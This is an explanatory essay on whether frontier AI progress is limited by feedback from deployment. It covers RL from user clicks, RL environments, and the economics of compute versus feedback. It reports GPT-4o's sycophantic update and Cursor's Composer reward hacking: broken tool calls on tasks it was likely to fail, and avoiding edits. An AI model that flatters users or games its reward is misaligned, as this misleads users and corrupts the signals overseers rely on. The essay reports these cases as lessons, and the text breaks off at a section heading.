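# Whether frontier AI progress is limited by feedback from deployment, and how evaluations could tell

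## What would it mean for AI progress to be limited by feedback from deployment?

Deployment feedback is what an AI developer learns from its model's use on real tasks, through logs, ratings, corrections, complaints, incidents and observed failures. Developers use it to build the next model. Some researchers now think feedback has become a bottleneck for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. This means that more feedback would speed up progress, while more of the other inputs, mainly computing power ("compute"), research staff and better algorithms, would do little.

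Tom Reed (2026) argues a strong version of this view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He says that an AI system improving itself inside a data centre, cut off from customers and markets, would get better at its tests and at little else. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the opposite bet, though he has doubts of his own. The bet is that a developer can produce general problem-solving skill by training a model on millions of automatically scored tasks, without any users. The two sides largely agree on how a model is made, so this section starts there.

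### How developers build a model, and where users come in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean text, code and images, much of it from the web. In pretraining, they run a neural network through billions or trillions of these examples and adjust its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not designed for a particular task.

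Post-training prepares the base model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer's software rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can reflect people's preferences between answers or, for verifiable tasks, come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers use thousands of simulated tasks with automatic scores, which they call RL environments. They alternate training and testing until the results meet their specification. Engineers then add a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and release the system. After release, they monitor its performance and fix problems.

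According to the same *Report*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models larger. This matters for the dispute because a user's thumbs-down or the log of a failed session is most obviously useful in post-training.

Users can affect the process at several points, most directly through the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data among the sources that developers of general-purpose models must disclose in a public summary. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, confirms that the company trained on data from people's interactions with the model. It can use chats and coding sessions where the user has sent feedback, reported a bug or otherwise agreed. Anthropic (2026) also lists user data as a source for two later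 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* likewise includes information that users provide or generate.

Feedback can also shape a model without becoming training data. An engineer who sees a model fail may build an RL environment around the failure, write a test for it, or change the harness. According to Reed, Mechanize, which makes RL environments, describes each one as a week of one engineer's work on one failure observed in a frontier model.

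A new model does not have to start from an earlier model's weights. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anything learned from the users of earlier models therefore had to reach Astra through data, training tasks, tests or the knowledge of the staff.

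These disclosures don't show how large the contribution is. Anthropic says Opus 5's training corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) but gives no figure for the part that came from users. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found vagueness and gaps in the summaries that developers have published, and a preliminary check found 46 models with no summary.

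### Three claims that writers run together

AI progress is limited by feedback from deployment if feedback is the scarcest input, the one on which an additional dollar or month would be best spent. This is a much stronger claim than that feedback contributes to progress, which is hard to deny because developers put effort into collecting it and training on it. It also differs from the claim, which people make or seem to make, that progress would stop without feedback. A bakery would stop without water, but if it is short of ovens, more water would not increase its output.

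Each claim needs different evidence. A single improvement traced to users is enough to show that feedback contributes to progress. To show that feedback is scarce, a researcher has to compare how much progress would come from more feedback with how much would come from more compute or more research, starting from where developers are today. To show that progress would stop without feedback, a researcher would want to observe a developer that gets none, but there may be no such developer because AI companies use their own models.

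*Grounded Scaling* (2026) builds something like the scarcity comparison into its definitions. It defines "quantitative scaling" as the capability gained from extra compute while the data and automatic checks stay the same. "Grounded scaling" is the change in that gain as the data and checks incorporate more verifiable information from the real world. The paper treats the recent record as consistent with a limit on what compute alone can achieve, which depends on the real-world information available. But this consistency is only weak evidence for such a limit, and real-world information is a wider category than deployment feedback, since it would seem to include laboratory measurements that need no users.

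A developer may have too little feedback, or it may have plenty and be unable to use it. Patel thinks the labs are in the second position. He argues in his essay that the most valuable information appears only in deployment, and that the labs throw it away, partly because today's training methods need far more examples than a single workplace supplies. If he is right, developers lack sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill from little data, and doubling the number of users would do little by itself.

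### Customers, staff and money

Deployment can be external, to customers and the public, or internal, to the developer's own staff and automated agents. Internal use also generates feedback, and Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 summary that it may train on data from its employees' use of model versions that stay inside the company. A developer that withholds a model from the public therefore loses feedback from customers but still gets it from staff. If progress continued anyway, that would be evidence against a need for outside users, but it wouldn't show whether the developer could have made the same progress without any feedback.

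How far staff can replace customers as a source of feedback depends on the task. An AI company employs many programmers, who find the faults in a coding model quickly because they work with it all day. Reed otherwise insists on deployment across the wider economy, but accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work. The company's staff do not treat patients or run election campaigns, so they can't find a model's faults in that work through their own daily use.

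*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in studying whether AI could speed up its own development. It separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect output in the economy. In its model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones lag, for instance because data on other practical work run short. A claim about "AI progress" therefore has to specify which capabilities it covers. Feedback might well limit a model's progress in medicine but have little effect on its progress in programming.

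Deployment also brings in money for training compute, a channel that Cunningham and colleagues treat separately from data. Better models raise output, which for a single company means revenue, and that revenue pays for more compute to improve the next model. Greater output also comes with more data, which improves the next model too. The strength of each loop depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a result that follows from a one per cent change in an input. The elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues say their model would need include those of capabilities to training compute and to data.

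A company that doubles its customers gets more revenue and more feedback at once, so sales and models improving together doesn't show that feedback caused the models to improve. To separate the two, suppose one company sells its model widely under contracts that bar it from training on customers' data, while a rival gives its model away, keeps the logs and lives on investors' money. If both have the same number of chips, the company with the logs should end up with the better model if feedback is the bottleneck, whereas the two models should stay about equally good if compute is.

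### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show what the two sides disagree about. The model below is an illustration, and its weights are invented.

Let P be the pace of progress, R the research input (compute, staff and algorithms taken together) and F the deployment feedback. Both inputs start at 1. Research has a weight of 0.7 and feedback a weight of 0.3. Economists often combine inputs by a constant-elasticity formula:

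P = (0.7 × R^ρ + 0.3 × F^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. The lower σ is, the more each input depends on the other. Since the weights sum to 1, P starts at 1 for every value of σ. We then multiply research by ten and hold feedback fixed.

If σ is 1, then ρ is 0, and the formula takes its limiting form, a product of powers: P = 10^0.7 × 1^0.3 ≈ 5.0. Progress has no ceiling in this case, since each further tenfold increase in research would bring another fivefold increase in progress.

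If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and P = 1 / (0.7/10 + 0.3/1) = 1 / 0.37 ≈ 2.7. As research grows, 0.7/R shrinks towards zero, so P approaches 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 but never exceeds it.

If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportion, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, so P equals the smaller of R and F. F is still 1, so P is still 1 despite the extra research.

The table adds one more step. After the tenfold increase in research, the developer doubles either research or feedback.

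| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress with ten times the research | If research then doubles | If feedback doubles instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When σ is 1, doubling research still raises progress more than doubling feedback does, even though feedback has not grown at all, so feedback contributes but is not a bottleneck. When σ is 0.5, doubling research adds about a tenth to progress and doubling feedback adds about two thirds, so feedback is a bottleneck. It was not one at the outset, when both inputs were 1. With the same σ, doubling research would then have raised progress to 1.5, and doubling feedback would have raised it only to 1.2. An input can become the bottleneck simply because the others have outgrown it, which fits the claim that feedback limits progress now but did not a few years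 ago.

Under the formula, feedback can also be necessary for progress without ever becoming a bottleneck in the sense used here. This happens when σ is 1, where progress falls to zero if feedback does. When σ is 2, research substitutes easily for feedback, and a developer with no feedback would still progress at 0.7², or 0.49, times today's pace.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that whether one input can hold back the rest depends on how complementary the inputs are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, applies the same formula to a different pair of inputs, compute and the thinking that researchers (human or artificial) contribute. With equal weights on the two inputs and compute held fixed, progress can reach at most 2 times today's pace if σ is 0.5, 32 times if σ is about 0.83, and 1,024 times if σ is about 0.91.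 The ceiling is so sensitive to σ that a modest error in estimating it could lead someone to mistake a hard limit for one that nobody would notice for years, or the reverse.

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust such ceilings, and most of them also apply to feedback. The available estimates of σ come from other parts of the economy, often where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI forecasts extrapolate the formula over several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because producers reorganise around whatever is abundant. A developer short of users has good reason to do the same, by simulating users or learning more from each one. Much of the disagreement is about whether these substitutes would work well enough.

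The value of σ is unsettled even for the inputs that economists have studied most. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for compute and research labour, using records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and the study did not include feedback as an input. On data in general, they cite some researchers who expect a shortage and others who do not, because they think most algorithmic progress makes the same data go further. The dispute over deployment feedback is about which row of the table is closest to the truth, and the answer may differ by type of task.

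### Why "raw intelligence" is hard to isolate

A model might fail at a job because it lacked feedback from deployment or because it lacks general ability, meaning what it can do across many kinds of task, including new ones. Writers on the subject often call this ability raw intelligence. To choose between these explanations, one has to measure general ability separately from everything else that helps a model succeed.

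The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, doubts that anyone can do this well at present. As tasks get longer, each training attempt takes more compute before it earns a score, so progress should slow down, but it does not appear to have done so. Part of his explanation is that capability depends on many traits besides intelligence. He recalls that in October 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly became able to carry out complex tasks from start to finish. Greater intelligence might explain that, but so might a larger working memory, more practice with the basic tools of a harness, better use of the material in the current session, or a manner better suited to coding products. Goedecke grants that one could call all of these intelligence, but a developer might instil them through a clever trick or a change to the model's standing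 instructions, without a large increase in compute.

Goedecke's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight discs take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles of different sizes and took the results as a measure of reasoning. According to Goedecke, the models that failed had recognised that the solution would take many hundreds of steps and declined to attempt it. The same models could write a program to solve the puzzle, or carry out any shorter stretch of the solution correctly, so he concludes that they lacked persistence.

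Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treats failure at the puzzle as evidence of a real limit in large language models, and says this limit makes grand hopes of their solving physics look foolish. Goedecke has the stronger argument if his description is accurate, since a model that can write the program evidently understands the procedure. But he says that all of the failures were refusals and gives no count. Besides, an employer who needs a thousand steps done correctly may not much care which trait the model lacks.

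Goedecke has what he calls a pet theory that training on longer and longer records of agents at work made models less likely to give up. Those records could come from simulated tasks or from real sessions with users, so a gain in persistence would fit either side's account of progress unless we knew which records the developer had used.

This is compatible with models having some general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a general factor, which means that models strong on one benchmark tend to be strong on the others. The paper also points out that the same models do badly on tasks that people find trivial, and it proposes separate tests of particular abilities, including abstract reasoning and spatial working memory. Reed thinks that models improve at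 the tasks they get to practise, and not by accumulating one underlying intelligence. The general factor is consistent with his view, because training models on many kinds of task at once would produce the same correlation. It also doesn't show whether compute or feedback from deployment caused the scores to rise, since the developers with the most compute may well also have the most users.

Suppose an agent fails to enter an invoice in a company's accounting software. If it reasoned badly, it might need more training compute. If it lost track of an earlier step, it might need a better memory, and if it gave up too soon, it might need one more line of instructions. If it met a menu unlike any in its training, it might need a record of somebody using that menu, or just the manual. A test that scores only whether the invoice was entered would give the agent a zero in every case.

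## How do lessons from a deployed model reach the next one, and how much do they help?

When an agent fails to enter an invoice correctly, its developer may never find out. The user might correct the entry by hand, click a thumbs-down button, write a complaint or go back to doing the job without the agent, and the developer's software will record only some of this. The developer then has to turn the record into something that changes the next model. A training program can turn a correction into a reward within hours. An engineer can rebuild the accounting software as a practice task, but that may take a week, and the task has no effect until the next round of training. The engineer can also add a line to the model's instructions the same afternoon, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next model may need the line too.

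### Training on clicks and edits

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described one of the faster loops. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of which suggestions people accept. The record can be simple. In an open-source imitation of the system, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass or the user makes some other edit.

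Software then turns the record into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. Jain's example gives the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so a model trained on this reward learns to show the likelier suggestion and withhold the other. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

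The training method works only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and wait for people to use it before it can calculate the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Assuming the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. That will please programmers, who find unwanted suggestions distracting, and Cursor could only have learned which ones were unwanted from users' behaviour. But it is weak evidence that Tab got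 better at programming. Jain notes that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would sometimes be unable to tell what the user will do next.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights, checks the result on its own test suites and releases it. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor used its test suites to catch significant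 regressions, so these figures describe satisfaction among its own users and don't show whether the model would do better elsewhere.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has an advantage over simulated tasks because it uses feedback from real users. Engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but software that imitates the programmer introduces errors. The advantage depends on quick feedback. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The team expects agents that work for hours in the background to receive it less often, though each judgement should be clearer because the user will be assessing a finished job. If so, the feedback loop will slow down as agents take on longer tasks.

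Live training also comes late in a model's development. Cursor's *Composer* describes training the original model with RL on difficult problems in large codebases. Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so much of its general ability came from another company's training run. Cursor attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, harder RL environments and new learning methods.

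### Learning from what people write back

Chatbot users often give feedback in their replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used another model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27 per cent of messages, users tried an earlier request again and included some feedback, such as asking for more detail. About 1 per cent of messages expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share of renewed requests with feedback was 83 per cent.

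The researchers used these conversations to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites a poor answer using the user's reply, and training then makes the rewrite more likely than the original. In the second, which needs no reply, software summarises each user's preferences from earlier conversations, a separate reward model scores 64 candidate answers on how well they suit that user, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

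The study is useful because each method had a control. For rewriting, the model answered the same requests afresh, without seeing its first attempt or the user's reply. For personal rewards, the reward model scored answers without knowing anything about the user. In the table, the first two rows show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original answer, and the other two give results on standard tests of instruction-following.

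| Test (score in %) | Before training | Rewrites without the user's reply | Rewrites with it | General reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the user's preferences | 38.2 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Overall judgement for the user | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 47.9 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 64.3 |

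Rewriting with users' replies raised the overall judgement by 19.5 points, but the control, which didn't use the replies, gained 13.8. The replies and personal histories made almost no difference on the standard tests, and on Arena-Hard the general reward scored slightly higher than the personal one, so the model mostly learned from its users how to suit those users. Both methods show a bigger advantage in AlpacaEval scores without the length correction, which suggests that some of that advantage came from longer answers.

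This comparison measures the value of people's reactions and personal histories, which are only part of what a developer gets from deployment. Both controls still trained on requests that real people had typed, which a developer without users would have had to write or buy.

Feedback helped little without filtering. When Jin and colleagues skipped the step that discards low-quality rewrites, the gains from rewriting shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5 on the user-based tests and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard ones. The developer therefore needs an independent way to tell good corrections from bad ones, and this study used other reward models. Training also worked better on conversations from 1,268 people, each of whom contributed only a few, than on the same amount of data from ten people. A company with many occasional users may thus learn more than one with a few heavy users, even if their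 logs are the same size.

The study's best evidence for an effect on general ability comes from a separate maths experiment, which trained the model on conversations in which simulated users pointed out errors. The model's average on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3 to 33.1, although it had practised only on maths. To simulate the users, the researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions from a dataset in which people had already marked each step as right or wrong, and generated comments saying, for example, that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The experiment suggests that a hint about where a mistake lies can improve reasoning more broadly, but it doesn't show that customers supply such hints or that a developer needs customers to get them.

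### Training on data from a public leaderboard

A different experiment varied the amount of usage data directly. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people submit a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers whose models appear there can collect the requests and votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, and asked how much it might help a developer.

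Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights three times, for the same number of steps. Arena data made up 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training mixture, and the rest was ordinary training examples in maths, code, languages and instruction-following. An AI judge then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. The three versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9. More Arena data made the model much better at Arena-like requests and, if anything, slightly worse at the exam.

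Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, objected to the claim of a 112 per cent gain (from 23.5 to 49.9). It pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the result can't establish where a model would rank on the live leaderboard. That is a fair criticism of the claim about rankings, but the experiment still measures the effect of training on requests like those in the test. Any company that trains on its own users' requests and then serves the same users is in a similar position.

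This evidence is less decisive about general ability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena, but their only test outside it was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model could become more helpful with many kinds of open-ended requests without scoring higher on such an exam. Also, 7.3 per cent of the Arena's requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a developer with recent data has already seen some of the next month's questions.

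### When users reward the wrong thing

Training on approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found after updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

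The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, and it suspects that changes to memory and fresher data also contributed, so the episode does not clearly show what training on ratings does.

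The same bias can enter twice, as it did when user approval helped to train OpenAI's update and then to justify its release. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released it.

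OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The more lasting lesson was about procedure. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good. An incident can therefore affect later models without supplying any training examples, because it changes which models the developer is willing to release. This works only for failures somebody has thought to test for. OpenAI also learned from public use that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before and which simulations based on older usage could easily have missed.

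Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about learning from users, though they accept that a model trained on live use will exploit any flaw in the reward (reward hacking). At one point, Cursor discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor began penalising the broken calls, and changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that Composer was editing less often. Jackson and colleagues argue that users with work to do will not tolerate such tricks for long, so each trick becomes something like a bug report, whereas in a simulation it would only raise the model's score.

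This may be true for programmers, whose code soon fails if it is wrong. But a person who receives bad advice along with a compliment may give it a thumbs-up and not discover the problem for months, if ever. Developers can therefore trust direct feedback more when users soon find out whether the answer was good.

### Building practice tasks out of failures

Most developers learn from users less directly, by training the model in RL environments built around its failures. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. A typical environment might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, a set of tasks such as producing a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the model's output with a reference solution.

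Developers build some environments themselves and commission others. The interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Exclusive use of the tasks costs four to five times as much. In September 2025, the press reported that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion.

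Making a good task is slow because the grader has to be hard to fool. A model may look up the solution or, in a coding task, find a later version of the code with the bug fixed. Each task also has to be at the right level of difficulty. The usual RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one would drop a task once the success rate reached about 70 per cent. A failure in the logs is therefore most useful when the model can almost do the task. If the model lacks the ability, the developer has to develop it some other way, perhaps with easier tasks, before practice on that failure will help.

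Poor tasks are expensive because of the compute used to train on them. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that an attempt at a task will soon use about 500,000 tokens. With 64 attempts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens, one training run spends $480 on each task, and a developer that uses the task five times spends $2,400. The paper argues that it makes little sense to spend that much on compute for a task that cost $100 to make. It describes data and compute as complementary, which corresponds to a low elasticity of substitution in the formula of the previous section. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an environment company that sells carefully made tasks and benefits if developers agree with this argument. The $15 price is also what customers pay for tokens, which may well be more than it costs a developer to produce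 them.

People in the business disagree about whether a shortage of experts limits their work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier developers, including environments that train models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent). He told Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that human expertise heavily limits the work, since there are few top specialists in attacking AI systems to hire. One founder in Barber and Denain's interviews said that experts aren't that hard to find, and that the difficulty is managing them and checking what they produce. Both may be right about their own fields, because attacking AI systems is a rarer skill than preparing spreadsheets. They also agree that haste ruins quality, and McIntyre warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

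Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic environments will severely hold back RL. This is different from a shortage of deployment feedback. Mechanize sells its environments to AI developers, does not train models and has no plans for a consumer product. Its engineers can find out what a frontier model gets wrong by giving it work they understand, without access to the developer's customers.

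Other builders do start from users' work. Cline, which makes a coding agent, runs an automated system that turns coding tasks from real user sessions into environments, according to a summary in ZenML's *Building Open-Source RL Environments from Real-World Coding Tasks for Model Training*. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor can also use its users' data this way. But programming tasks are also plentiful outside user sessions. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects them from existing software projects in many programming languages. Many of those projects' records would exist even if nobody had ever deployed an AI model. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) suggests that real problems can be valuable even in modest numbers. It describes assembling 1,000 of them and training a model on examples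 of repair work, which brought it close to the performance of GPT-4.1, a model 56 times larger. Accounting and nursing have no comparable public archive of problems, attempted solutions and tests, so environment builders in those fields depend more on experts or users.

### The harness and the developer's own staff

A developer can often fix a failure faster by changing the harness than by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with its late-night change to GPT-4o's instructions. Such a change reaches the next model fully only if the developer carries it over or trains the next model to work with it. Cursor, for example, trains Composer with the product's own search and editing tools. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano said the training environments must resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes tell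 when it is in a fake one.

Lessons about the harness may not last. In the talk that ZenML summarises, Cline's head of AI argues that the industry has put too much effort into elaborate harnesses when frontier models can succeed with simpler ones. A workaround for one model's weakness becomes useless, or even a hindrance, if the next model no longer has it. A failure that has been recorded as a test stays useful for longer, at least until every model passes it.

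The developer's own staff provide the quickest feedback, and they can describe a fault in technical terms. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Cursor speaker said the company had built an internal benchmark from its own code and ways of working, with the aim of making a version of Composer that its developers would use every day. One change that helped was teaching the model to use several tools at once and to make good use of the company's search tool.

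Frontier developers now use their own models very heavily. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to company figures reported in Liberty's newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). Liberty also quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that having Astra before its general release had raised his team's productivity so much that it moved some plans forward by six months.

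Sottiaux's remark, though, is about labour, which is easily confused with feedback. A programmer who uses an unreleased model gets more work done and may also notice what the model does badly. The extra work would speed up the next model even if nobody recorded the current one's faults. To estimate what OpenAI learns from internal use, one would need to know how many of the agents' failures became tests, environments or training examples, and neither the workday figure nor Sottiaux's remark is evidence of that.

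### Do the fixes cure the cause?

A developer that collects failures and repairs them one by one may leave their underlying cause in place. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Ottawa, gives an example from self-driving cars. In 2023 an autonomous vehicle was in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine that had its lights on. The researchers infer that the developer probably fixed that case, since no similar crashes with fire engines came to light. In 2025 a vehicle with the same system had a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus that also had its lights on. The researchers think both crashes happened because the system failed to stop for public service vehicles standing in traffic with people nearby, and that the first repair didn't correct this.

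They add a simple mathematical model. Suppose a deployed system has M undiscovered faults, each equally likely to appear in any round of use, and suppose the developer repairs a fault that appears with probability p. The expected number of rounds needed to repair them all is

(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

For 1,000 faults and a repair rate of one half, this comes to about 15,000 rounds. The last few faults take most of that time, because by then the developer sees a fault it has already fixed in almost every round. The first 500 repairs take about 1,400 rounds, and the final repair alone takes 2,000.

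Now suppose the faults fall into 100 groups of ten, each with its own common cause, and the developer tries to repair the whole group whenever one member appears. Even if only a quarter of these attempts succeed, the expected number of rounds falls to about 2,100. If one in twenty succeeds, it is about 10,400, still fewer than repairing the faults one at a time would take. This advantage depends on the developer knowing which faults share a cause, which the calculation assumes. The calculation also assumes that repairs never create new faults, although the GPT-4o update did.

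Fixes to a language model may spread further than this model allows. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, comments on mistakes in maths also improved answers to science questions. The Arena data did not improve MMLU scores. A plausible reason is that finding a mistaken step in an argument is useful in many subjects, whereas knowing what Arena voters like is useful mainly on the Arena. But nobody compared the two kinds of training on the same tests.

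The Arena experiment also gives a rough idea of how quickly the gains from more data shrink. Each training run used about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). The first 50,000 or so Arena examples raised the win rate by 19.2 percentage points, and the next 67,000 raised it by only 7.2. Three runs are too few to estimate the shape of the decline, and the Arena data displaced other training data that may have been more useful as Arena's share of the mixture grew. Still, the smaller second gain is consistent with Chang and colleagues' model, in which common faults turn up early and each later one is harder to find.

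Whether a developer runs short of feedback then depends heavily on how often people do the task in question. At Cursor's 400 million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in a million appears about 400 times daily, which gives the company plenty of examples to learn from. If customers instead asked an agent to close a company's annual accounts 1,000 times a day, a fault with the same frequency would appear about once every three years, and the developer might not learn of it until auditors found it.

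## Why do some researchers expect deployment to set the pace?

A fault that only auditors can find is a nuisance for a company that sells accounting agents, and Reed thinks the same difficulty will determine how fast AI improves at most work other than programming. He disputes a popular forecast in which AI systems take over AI research, each generation builds a better successor, and superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task) soon follows. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, allows about a year for this after coding is fully automated. In this forecast, all of this progress could happen inside data centres, before most businesses had found much use for the earlier models.

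Reed doesn't dispute that AI may take over AI research, but he denies that everything else would quickly follow. He thinks getting good at solving problems requires a supply of them, which comes only from slow, often painful contact with the real world. He warns that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly, and that he would welcome the conclusion, but he states his premises clearly enough for a reader to check each one.

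### Models improve at what they practise

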